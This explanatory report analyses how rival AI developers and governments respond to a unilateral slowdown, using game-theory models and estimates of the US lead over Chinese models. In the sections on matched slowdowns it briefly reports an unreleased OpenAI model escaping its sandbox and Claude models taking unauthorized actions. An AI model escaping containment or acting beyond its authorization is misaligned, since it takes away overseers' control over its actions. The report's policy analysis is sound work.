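# How rival AI developers and states respond to a unilateral slowdown

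## What a unilateral slowdown is and how rivals can respond

A unilateral slowdown is a decision by one AI developer or state to train, release or use more capable AI later than it could, with no agreement binding its rivals to do the same. The usual motive is safety. The developer wants time to protect a model against theft, or to check that it behaves as intended, before building something stronger. Any developer that slows down alone has to ask whether others will do the same. Gangwar (2026) raised this question in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, when Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced that delay on 30 November 2026.

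A six-week pause can change who is in front when the leader is only months ahead, though it would hardly matter if the lead were five years. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models.

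### The developers, the governments and some vocabulary

The frontier is the set of the most capable AI models in existence at a given time. Developers often test and use a new model for a while before releasing it, so the public frontier, which counts only released models, is somewhat behind the real one. The main American developers are OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic, Google DeepMind (Gemini), xAI (Grok) and Meta. The main Chinese developers are DeepSeek, Alibaba (Qwen), Moonshot (Kimi) and Zhipu.

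Building a frontier model starts with pretraining, usually the largest stage, in which the model learns to predict a very large body of text and other data. In the shorter stages that follow, together called post-training, it learns to follow instructions, work through problems and refuse harmful requests. Every stage requires computing power, or compute, which comes mainly from specialised chips.

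Governments have the most direct control over compute. Since October 2022, the United States has used export controls to restrict China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, published by the news site Transformer, traces the origins of this policy. China also controls what its own companies release, requiring their models to pass safety and content reviews first, according to Hajdari (2026) in *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit*. The response to an American slowdown could therefore come from a company, a government, or a company under its government's oversight.

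A lead is the number of months since the leader first had the capability that the follower has now. If a Chinese model can do in December what the best American model could do in June, the American lead is six months. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) objects that people who talk about leading in AI seldom say on which capabilities, by how much or for how long, and that they assume a slightly better model will bring military domination without considering manufacturing, energy and alliances. These objections seem right, since a lead in months compares only models, and its value to a country has to be argued separately.

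### Four kinds of slowdown

"Slowing down" can mean at least four different acts, which differ in what a rival can see and what the rival loses access to.

A developer can slow down by **starting a training run later**, as Anthropic did in November, but outsiders can see almost no sign of the delay. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, notes that the company's current models stay on sale as before. One reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one generation and would have spent those weeks on post-training anyway. Another replied that a fake pause announced so publicly would bring out a whistleblower. That is some reassurance, but a rival would be relying on someone it doesn't know to speak up.

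When a developer starts pretraining late, a rival loses nothing at first. The effect comes months later, when the model that the rival would have had to beat, or could have learned from, arrives late. Even then, the effect may be small if research continues during the delay. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), by Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives a model-based estimate that a six-week pretraining delay of this sort pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland thinks the true figure is a little higher.

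Anthropic is among the developers that have withheld a finished model. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei saying that the company paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect and block dangerous requests. Unless the developer explains the delay, rivals can't tell a model held back for safety from one that is running late.

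Here the rival immediately loses the chance to test the new model, study its answers and find out exactly what has become possible, but it faces less competition for customers. The developer can keep using the model internally, so its actual lead may stay the same while its public lead shrinks.

**Limiting who may use a model.** A developer can release a model to a few chosen partners first. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic have done this. Rivals know that the model exists, and perhaps how it scores on tests, but they can't easily get access to it. The developer gives up only some of its sales.

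The limit can also apply to the developer's own staff. In another passage that Johnson quotes, Amodei said Anthropic delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. Outsiders would not have noticed the delay, but limiting internal use can slow the developer more, because its researchers and engineers use these models in their daily work.

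A developer can slow down by waiting before it uses a new model to build the next one. AI systems now do part of the work of improving their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reported that Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait before it uses its most advanced models for this work. Amodei wants legislation to set a longer wait for all frontier companies, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first.

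The wait applies only to the maker's own research. The company can still sell the model in the meantime, so a rival need not lose anything. This wait also has the larger estimated effect. If Anthropic kept to the 14 days throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, Lifland expects full automation of that research to arrive about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. For the 60-to-90-day version, the estimated delays are about two months for AI research and three and a half to five months for white-collar work, on the generous assumption that the rule covers every incremental improvement from January 2027. All of these estimates are medians of wide distributions, from one group's model of a process that nobody has yet observed from start to finish.

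Rivals and customers can most easily notice a missing or restricted product, but holding back a product need not slow research. The waiting period would slow research more, but it happens entirely inside the company, so they would find it harder to notice.

A rival that might be willing to slow down in return must largely trust that the first developer has slowed, or find someone who can check. When Anthropic floated a global mechanism for slowing AI, it said that a pause would hold only if the leading labs took part and could credibly show that they had slowed (Scientific American, *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*). Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) proposes giving outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have, and Anthropic committed to doing this without waiting for anyone else.

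### Matched, ignored or exploited

A rival *matches* a slowdown when it slows down as well. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused frontier training in August 2026 after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. About two weeks later, Axios reported that Anthropic had paused some training too. This was a match in effect, but it is less clear that OpenAI's pause caused Anthropic's, since Claude models had also taken unauthorized actions, which gave Anthropic reason enough to stop. Knowing why Anthropic paused would be more useful for predicting what a rival will do next time than knowing that the two pauses coincided.

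A rival *ignores* a slowdown when it carries on as before. The closest early example is Beijing's reaction in July 2026, when more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to help pace the industry. Hajdari found no sign that China wanted to slow down. (What Beijing passed over was a petition, of course, and a petition costs its signers much less than a pause costs a company.)

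A rival *exploits* a slowdown when it speeds up, or takes customers, staff or position, because the other has slowed. For example, if one company holds back a finished model over safety worries, a competitor exploits the pause by moving its own launch forward a month to sign up the waiting buyers. If the competitor launches on its planned date instead, it is only ignoring the pause, even though it would win many of the same buyers.

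A loss of ground doesn't show how rivals responded. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that a pause in September came "at a real competitive cost". OpenAI could have lost ground because rivals reacted to the pause or because they carried on as planned. Telling which happened would require knowing the rivals' plans from before the pause, which companies rarely publish. A rival might also mix responses, for example by delaying its own training run while hiring impatient engineers from the company that slowed down.

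### When there is less to copy

A fast follower, meaning a developer that reaches a capability soon after the leader, may also slow down without deciding to, because part of its speed comes from learning from the leader's work. One way to learn is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. The follower sends the stronger model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. It still needs compute and skill, but it doesn't have to discover everything for itself.

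Open weights are another route. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and when a developer publishes them, anyone can download, run and modify the model. Hajdari compares open models to a published recipe and closed ones to a restaurant dish. This slightly overstates what weights alone provide, since they give the user a working model but often not the data or methods used to build it. A later slowdown cannot withdraw weights that are already public.

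If the leader stops releasing new models, a follower that relies on copying will eventually run short of new material. How soon depends on the kind of slowdown. Withholding a model or restricting access to it cuts the supply immediately. Delaying a training run cuts it only when the missing model would have been released, and a delay that applies only to the leader's own research cuts it only once later models are late. The follower could then appear to be matching the leader's slowdown, but it has made no promise to do so and may speed up again once it finds its own way to advance.

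It is unclear how strong the effect is. RogerDearnaley, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, suspects that Anthropic and OpenAI have made distillation much harder for Chinese companies, that those companies are starting to fall behind as a result, and that this is partly why American labs now feel able to slow down. The comment includes no measurements.

### What the response does to later choices

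The time a developer gains by slowing down is valuable only if the developer can use it and, when it ends, is still in a position to choose.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei writes that a pause made little sense when people proposed one in 2023. The models of the day could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so researchers would have had little to study. Current models can do both, and Amodei thinks an extra year or two spent on alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that companies needed to put serious preventative controls in place during the slowdown, and that these still seemed to be missing.

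Rivals can affect only the other condition. A developer that is still ahead or level when its pause ends can resume development, wait longer or bargain. If a less careful competitor has overtaken it, it can still do excellent safety research, but others will largely decide what to build next. People draw two opposite conclusions from this.

One argument for a unilateral slowdown is that it preserves options. Lifland would have the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and the Chinese leadership seemed set on racing regardless, American developers would resume, as slowly as they could without losing. The argument depends on that last step, because developers can reverse a pause but perhaps not the creation of a dangerous system. Mowshowitz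 (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. Lifland doesn't think the lead is enough by itself. On this view, making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the lead, so the pause has to end in an agreement.

The other conclusion is that slowing down gives up options, because bargaining depends on having a lead and a rival will take it. Leavy (2026) makes this argument in the headline *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. The argument predates current models. Transformer quotes Meta's Mark Zuckerberg warning the US Senate in 2018 that restrictions on facial recognition would leave American companies behind Chinese ones, and reports that opponents of a California bill on AI safety testing claimed in 2024 that it would let China take the lead.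 Amodei accepts part of the argument. In a passage quoted in Ortutay's (2026) *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he says a full stop is infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build AI first.

RogerDearnaley illustrates the case against stopping alone with rough numbers. Suppose a careful company moving fast has about an 80% chance of things going right, and the chance is only 60% if others do the same work. Stopping unilaterally then lowers the chance from 80% to 60%. This assumes that the others continue at full speed. If they slowed down too, the company would be comparing its 80% with the odds after everyone had had more time, which ought to be better than the odds in a rush. So two people could agree on every risk estimate here and still disagree about pausing, because they expect different responses from rivals.

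People may also expect different things of China. Transformer argues that American companies have oversold the race, noting that China's AI+ Initiative, its most comprehensive national AI plan, focuses on spreading AI through the economy and does not mention artificial general intelligence. A government with that priority might well ignore an American pause rather than rush to exploit it. Bauschard doubts much of the race story but still holds that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues.

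Both camps include people with something to gain. According to Transformer, the "race with China" has been a dependable argument for companies that want less regulation or more government contracts. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei's call to slow down came from the company that was winning at the time.

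## When it pays a rival to match restraint: the game theory

Whether a rival matches, ignores or exploits a slowdown depends partly on what it would gain by racing while the other side holds back. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, can express that gain in numbers. Suppose two developers each choose between slowing and racing without knowing the other's choice. The payoffs here are made up, and higher numbers are better.

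| | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Both slow | 4 each | 4 each |
| Both race | 2 each | 2 each |
| One races alone | 5 for the racer, 0 for the other | 3 for the racer, 0 for the other |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a developer does better by racing whatever its rival does. It gets 5 instead of 4 if the rival slows, and 2 instead of 0 if the rival races. So both race and get 2 each, though they would get 4 each if both slowed. If they play only once, promises don't help, because a developer that fully believed its rival's promise to slow would still do better by racing.

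The stag hunt is named after hunters who can bring down a stag only together, though each can catch a rabbit alone. Suppose two developers get 4 each if both slow down and 2 each if both race. If only one slows, it gets 0 and the racer gets only 3, perhaps because the racer also risks a disaster. Each developer then does best by doing whatever its rival does. If the rival slows with probability p, slowing pays 4p on average and racing pays 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Slowing is therefore better when p > 2/3. A developer that is 60% sure its rival will slow will race (2.6 against 2.4), even though both would be better off if both slowed.

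Public statements make it hard to tell which game people think they are in. The economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) recall in *Racing to Ruin* that Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis was asked in January 2026 whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too, and answered "I think so." That answer fits both games, because mutual slowing beats mutual racing in each. Asking whether he would still pause if he knew he could race ahead alone would reveal more.

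### Repeating the game, and why verification matters

Developers make this choice repeatedly, so restraint can last even in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each slows for as long as the other does but races forever once it catches the other cheating, a strategy economists call a grim trigger. Let δ be the discount factor, the weight a developer gives to a payoff one period from now compared with the same payoff today.

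Slowing forever is worth 4/(1 − δ). Cheating is worth 5 once and 2 in every later period, for a discounted total of 5 + 2δ/(1 − δ). Multiplying both totals by (1 − δ) shows that restraint holds if 4 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + 2δ, which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/3, so even a fairly impatient developer would keep its promise.

If cheating goes undetected for k periods, the cheat collects 5 in each period before its payoff falls to 2. The condition then becomes 4 ≥ 5(1 − δᵏ) + 2δᵏ, or δᵏ ≥ 1/3. When k is 6, δ must be at least about 0.83.

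The discount factor has to cover the chance that the game ends, as well as how much less a developer cares about the future. If a period is a month, few companies are impatient enough for impatience alone to put them below 0.83. But if a developer thinks there is a 20% chance each month that somebody gains a decisive and permanent advantage, its discount factor can't be above 0.8. It would then cheat if it could hide a training run for six months, but not if its rival would find out after one. An inspector who can't punish anybody may therefore still make restraint possible by making cheating visible sooner.

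### "Racing to the precipice"

The best-known formal model of an AI race, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), predates the rivalry between today's AI companies. In the model, n teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity, so at e = 1 another team's success is as bad as a disaster.

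When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each of n teams chooses a safety level of s = μ/(en), or total safety if that is more than 1. If μ = 2 and e = 1, two teams take full precautions and the risk of disaster is zero. Five teams choose s = 0.4, which makes the risk 60%. With more competitors, each team is less likely to win anyway, so it has less to lose by making its own AI more dangerous.

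Disaster can become more likely when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. With two teams and the same values of μ and e, the formulas give a disaster risk of 33% if each team knows only its own capability, and 42% if everyone's capability is public. When capabilities are public, the leader can see how far ahead it is and takes only as much safety as it can without losing its lead. If the teams are almost level, that is almost none. The risk is always lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, but public information can be safer than private information when μ and enmity are both low. When teams know only their own capability and μ is high, adding teams reduces the risk.

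Teams in this model learn how good their rivals are, whereas verification shows whether a rival has done what it promised, so the result need not undercut the case for verification. The teams also choose only once, so none can respond to a broken promise. In practice an inspector might reveal both kinds of information, so it would help to have inspections that confirm a pause while revealing little about the AI models.

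### Models from 2025 and 2026

Newer work mostly examines when the prisoner's dilemma becomes a game in which cooperation is easier. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), from the research organisation RAND, models two countries that each choose a baseline or an accelerated pace. Exactly one of them is first to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most or all tasks that matter economically or militarily. That country receives A and the other receives B. If either country accelerated, both also lose c because of the added danger.

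Let x be the chance that a country at the baseline pace still wins against one that accelerates. Accelerating alone then raises a country's chance of winning from one half to 1 − x. That gain is worth (0.5 − x)(A − B), where A − B is how much more winning is worth than losing. If the gain is more than c, the expected harm from the danger, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is less, they are in a coordination game like the stag hunt. For instance, if A − B is 100 and x is 0.3, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a coordination game once c passes 20.

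In the repeated version of the game, AGI may arrive in any round and end play. Restraint is easier when arrival is unlikely, because the ordinary returns from AI matter more. Two countries might therefore keep to a slower pace while AGI seems distant but abandon it as AGI seems to get close, when slowing down would matter most.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states, one of which can be ahead. Each state either pauses, which is treated as completely safe, or races, with a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins. C is the harm from losing control, measured against the value of winning safely, which is set at 1. The formulas give two thresholds for the case where the states are level, the winner takes everything and the more capable state usually wins. A pause by both is stable once C is above about 1.6, but a state would pause while its rival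 raced only if C were above about 8.9.

This changes a good deal if one state has a lead slightly larger than the boost a rival gets from racing (0.2 against 0.15 in the model's units). The leader then pauses once C passes about 1.4, whatever the follower does, because it will probably win anyway. The follower only pauses once C passes about 3.6. Between those values, the leader slows and the follower exploits it, which Roussel and colleagues call "subversion". So slowing down could be in the leader's interest even when the follower won't do the same.

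The response can also change over time. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that continuously adjust their speed while safety research advances at a steady rate. Whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. An equilibrium is a situation in which neither firm gains by changing course alone. When the risk is low, racing is an equilibrium and lasting restraint is not, while at high risk restraint is an equilibrium and unrestrained racing is not. At intermediate risk, both can be equilibria, and the leader's choice depends on what it expects the follower to do after catching up. In one example, a leader that slows down against a rival that never will gets a payoff of 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 from racing immediately.

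Even in the cooperative equilibrium, the follower races until it catches up and only then slows down, so the leader has to be willing to lose its lead. An observer watching the first few months would probably conclude that the follower was ignoring or exploiting the slowdown.

Fudenberg and Koh also let firms hide new models until release. In the range of risk where the threat of a renewed race sustains restraint, that restraint survives only if the delay before rivals discover a new model is short enough, much as in the calculation with k above. They suggest that evaluators inside the companies could shorten this delay. Their *Racing to Ruin* assumes that stopping is permanent and that each firm suspects the other may never stop. Faster news then makes it safer to stop first, but it also reduces what a firm loses by continuing until the other has stopped. At moderate levels of trust, a small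 increase in transparency can therefore destroy an agreement to stop together, while a larger increase makes it worthwhile to stop first.

### The security dilemma

These models mostly assume that a rival can interpret what it sees. In the security dilemma, which the political scientist Robert Jervis analysed in 1978, one country's efforts to protect itself can make others feel threatened. They arm in response, and everyone may end up less safe although nobody planned to attack. Abraham and colleagues note that this is especially likely when defensive and offensive capabilities look the same. The problem is severe with AI. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in a 2025 collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, that AI's civilian and military uses are deeply integrated and often functionally identical.

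Slowing down ought to reverse the spiral, but the rival sees only the pause and has to guess the reason for it. It might see weakness and conclude that the leader has run out of money or ideas, or that its new model doesn't work. It might suspect that the leader has stopped only in public and is continuing internally, hoping that others will really stop. A sceptic in Beijing could point to Lifland's estimate that a six-week pretraining delay sets dangerous capabilities back by only a few days. Or the rival might see the pause as an invitation to slow down too.

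These readings affect different numbers in the stag hunt. Suspicion of a trick lowers p, the chance that the leader is really slowing. A belief that the leader is weak leaves p high but raises the rival's payoff from racing alone, because the rival expects to win more easily. If that payoff rises from 3 to 5, the rival is back in a prisoner's dilemma. The slowdown works as an invitation only if the rival believes that the leader has slowed and could speed up again. A leader would therefore do better to slow down when it is visibly doing well and to let outsiders check that it has slowed.

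### Which game are the United States and China playing?

The strongest argument for treating the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma is that one side could gain a permanent lead by cheating. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes two people who hold this view before arguing against it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that any government worried enough about superintelligence to want a treaty would also realise that being months behind could mean being behind permanently. Hunter Ash adds that a country can hold nuclear weapons in reserve to retaliate, but building superintelligence is the same act as using it, so a country that held back would have nothing to retaliate with. If this view is right, repeating the game doesn't encourage restraint, because there is no later round in which to punish a cheat.

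*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) puts a similar view into a formula, in which a country's security is its own capability minus some multiple of its rival's, so a country that pauses alone immediately loses security. This is less persuasive, because the formula has no term for a catastrophe that hits both countries, and avoiding one is the main reason to slow down.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, start from the same belief that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, but reach the opposite conclusion. They argue that a race to build something so powerful risks war between great powers, loss of control over the AI, and the undermining of liberal democracy. States that put survival first should therefore prefer mutual restraint, but they don't trust each other enough.

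The LessWrong post calculates how high the risk of disaster must be to make the game a stag hunt. Suppose that a state racing alone wins a prize W with probability 1 − q and causes a disaster of size D with probability q, while a mutual pause is worth 0. Racing alone beats the pause only if (1 − q)W > qD, which means q < W/(W + D). The risk must therefore exceed 10% if disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 50% if the two are equally large. One commenter objects that W could be enormous to a leader who expects superintelligence to extend their own life.

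That formula doesn't include how bad it would be to lose the race, and the post treats this as an answer to Ash. But fear of losing still matters in a stag hunt, because it raises how confident each side must be that the other will slow down too. In the table above, if slowing alone had a payoff of −4 instead of 0, the expected payoff from slowing would be 8p − 4, and p would have to be above 6/7 instead of 2/3. Aschenbrenner could be wrong about which game this is and still be right that the two countries won't trust each other enough to slow down.

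*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a bleaker reason for doubt, which is that a catastrophe that hits everyone cancels out of each side's decision. This makes sense when the rival will race anyway, because the danger then exists whatever a country does. The argument is much weaker when the rival has paused, because the only danger is then what the country would create by racing. It therefore better explains why two countries already racing may not stop than why a pause would break down.

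Beliefs about loss of control can therefore change the game, but only if both governments hold them. If Washington had the stag hunt's payoffs and Beijing had the prisoner's dilemma's, Beijing would race, and Washington, expecting this, would race too. The post notes that Amodei and Elon Musk have put the risk at 10% or more, and that Xi Jinping has mentioned loss of control in a speech. Neither fact shows how a government would weigh that risk against falling behind. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept even a double-digit risk if falling behind seemed unacceptable. For now it seems safer to plan for a prisoner's dilemma, though better evidence of the danger could turn it into a stag hunt.

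### Where the models fall short

Restraint is harder to sustain with more than two players. Suppose five developers are in a stag hunt that one racer can spoil. A developer that is 90% sure that each of its four rivals will hold back, independently of the others, can be only about 66% sure that all of them will, which is just short of two-thirds. More competition can also reduce safety directly. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more firms, the firms shift towards speed. Above a critical number of firms, they race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

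Unequal positions matter too, as the subversion case showed, and people may react to being behind more strongly than the payoffs would suggest. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that falling behind led to unsafe development in its experimental game. The game also has the familiar middle range of risk. If companies must commit to always playing safe or always playing unsafe, both are equilibria when an unsafe company's risk of losing everything is between about 52% and 92%.

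Treating each country as one player also hides the competition within it. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Ferguson (2026) describes two simultaneous races, one among a handful of companies and one between two superpowers. The same slowdown can draw a different response in each race. For example, American competitors might match it while Chinese ones carry on. A company also can't promise restraint on its government's behalf. Governments have internal contests too, and Roussel and colleagues point out that a president facing an election every four years may neglect the country's long-term interest. In the repeated game, this neglect corresponds to a lower discount factor.

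Finally, the prize may be much smaller than racers think. James Fearon, in the Kreps and colleagues collection, argues that AGI would not give a country a reliable way to disarm a nuclear-armed rival, so even a huge economic and military lead would not make it safe to invade one. In Abraham and colleagues' model, a smaller gap between A and B means a smaller danger is enough to end the prisoner's dilemma. If followers could copy so cheaply that coming second was better than coming first, neither country would accelerate. But leaders act on how big they believe the prize is, and a government that sees neither a decisive prize nor a serious danger would probably ignore a rival's slowdown.

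## How far Chinese developers are behind, and how the gap is measured

A leader deciding whether to slow down alone needs to know how far ahead it is. Estimates of the American lead over China in 2026 mostly range from about two to eight months, and some of the estimates that differ most are for the same Chinese model. Much of the disagreement comes from measuring the lead in different ways.

### From test scores to months

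Researchers start with benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for AI models, such as maths problems or software bugs to fix. No single benchmark works for long, because it can't show which model is best when all of them fail or when every good one scores close to 100%. Evaluators therefore combine many benchmarks into one index.

Item response theory, a method from exam marking, is one way to compare models that took different tests. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), which tests models for the US government, uses a simple version that gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ. The model's chance of solving the task is 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)). If ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%, and if ability is one unit higher, it is about 73%. CAISI then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. A given score on harder tasks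 therefore implies a higher ability.

The research institute Epoch AI uses a similar approach for its Epoch Capabilities Index. On this index, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150.

The remaining steps are to take the follower's best score on a given day and find when the leader first reached it. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.0. The first American model to score at least that high was Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.1), released on 18 November 2025, so K2.6 was five months behind.

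Epoch AI measured the gap for every day from 2023 to around the end of 2025 and found that Chinese models were 7 months behind on average. The gap was never less than 4 months, and it reached 14 months in May 2024, just before a Chinese model passed the original GPT-4. Averaging over every day gives a larger figure than the typical delay when a Chinese model launches, because the gap grows by a day each day until a better Chinese model is released.

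Epoch AI has also compared open-weight models with closed ones, which is a similar comparison because nearly all leading Chinese models have had open weights while leading American models have been closed. Open models were on average three months behind in its October 2025 analysis, and four months behind between January and late May 2026. The October figure is well below the seven-month gap for China, partly because the best open models in 2023 and early 2024 often came from Meta.

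### Why eight points can mean four months or seven

In the 2026 comparison, Epoch AI also measured an average gap of 8 points. The frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. At that rate, gaining 8 points would take nearly seven months (8/14 × 12), but counting back to earlier models gave a gap of four months.

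Much of the difference comes from how Epoch AI treated statistical ties. Because index scores are uncertain, it reran its calculation many times on resampled data and counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the older closed model in at least 5% of the reruns. An open model could therefore count as caught up with a lower score, as long as the older model wasn't clearly better. When Epoch AI required a strictly higher score, the average gap rose from four months to six.

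For example, Kimi K2.6's plausible range of scores overlaps with Gemini 3 Pro's, so the two might well count as tied. Counting instead from the next American model to take the lead, GPT-5.2 Pro on 11 December 2025, cuts K2.6's delay from 5.0 months to 4.3.

The other reason is that progress isn't smooth. The 14 points a year is a straight line through almost two years of releases, and American models were below that line in autumn 2025 before catching up with it. On the line, the United States reached K2.6's score at the end of August 2025, which would put K2.6 7.6 months behind. In fact no American model got there until November. Between then and late April 2026 the frontier rose from 153.1 to 161.7, a rate of about 20 points a year, and at that rate 8 points takes less than five months. (Other start and end dates would give other rates.)

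All three delays for K2.6 come from the same scores. Six months is probably the fairest average for early 2026, because the four-month figure is based on counting the follower as caught up whenever two models are close.

### The catch-up, model by model

The delays below use the simplest rule, counting from the first American model that scored at least as high as the Chinese model. The scores are Epoch AI's as of 1 September 2026.

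| Chinese model | Release | Score | First US model at or above that score | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 133.1 | o1-mini | 3.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 139.7 | o1 | 1.1 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 146.1 | o3 | 6.7 |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 151.0 | Gemini 3 Pro | 5.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 149.2 | GPT-5 | 8.5 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 4.4 |

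DeepSeek-V3 could be three to ten months behind, depending on the index. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports results on four benchmarks from the period, run for the research firm SemiAnalysis. V3 scored almost level with GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released seven and a half months earlier. The widest estimate comes from *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), which uses the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis to match V3 with Claude 3 Opus, a model 9.8 months older. The current version of that index consists of hard, recent benchmarks. Older models all do badly on these, so their order is unreliable and the 9.8 months deserves less weight than the other two figures.

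**DeepSeek-R1** followed less than four weeks later. It was DeepSeek's answer to OpenAI's reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini, released on 12 September 2024. R1 scored above both on Epoch AI's index but below the full o1, which OpenAI had released 34 days before R1. The 1.1 months in the table therefore slightly understates R1's lag. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives a lag of 130 days, which matches the time since o1-preview and o1-mini came out. Raschka uses another Artificial Analysis index, the Progress Index, which puts models from different years on a common scale.

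Chinese models then fell further behind for most of 2025. CAISI (2025) found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model when it came out that November, but was still behind the leading American models. On Epoch AI's index, it was almost seven months behind.

Estimates of the gap disagree most sharply for DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI put it about eight months behind, level with GPT-5, while DeepSeek's own results suggested it was about as good as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which were only two months old. Epoch AI's scores also match V4 with GPT-5, which makes it less likely that CAISI, an American government body, underrated a Chinese model. But eight months probably overstates how far behind China was, because Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model released four days before V4, scored higher on Epoch AI's index.

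**Kimi K3**'s release in July caused much more excitement. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 had beaten Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI, at front-end coding in tests by the evaluator Arena. But *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), estimated that K3 was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on Epoch AI's index. The lower figure counts from the first American model that scored above K3, and the higher figure from the last model that scored below it. The same calculation on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index gave a gap of only 1.2 to 1.6 months.

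That index gives 58% of its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems, which K3 did well on. K3 did much worse on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, where it scored below the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro. The claim that China had caught up was therefore roughly true for some kinds of coding but not for general ability.

Kimi K3.1 Pro followed in October. When Moonshot published the model's weights on 4 November, its score matched that of Claude Fable 5.1, which was 64 days old. By 3 December the gap had grown to 93 days because no better open model had appeared in the meantime. Raschka dates K3.1 Pro from the publication of its weights, so the delay to its launch was a little shorter than 64 days.

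Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max in mid-November and claimed it rivals Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Raschka's open-weight comparison leaves it out because Alibaba kept the weights closed. A developer's own claim is weak evidence of a match, as V4 showed. But if Chinese companies keep more of their best models closed, the open-weight gap will become a worse guide to what China can do.

### Public and private tests

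Developers can see the questions on a public benchmark and train their models on them or on similar tasks. A model can then score well without being equally good at unfamiliar work. Private benchmarks make such training harder. In spring 2026, open models were 8 to 10 months behind closed ones on private benchmarks but 4 to 6 months behind on public ones.

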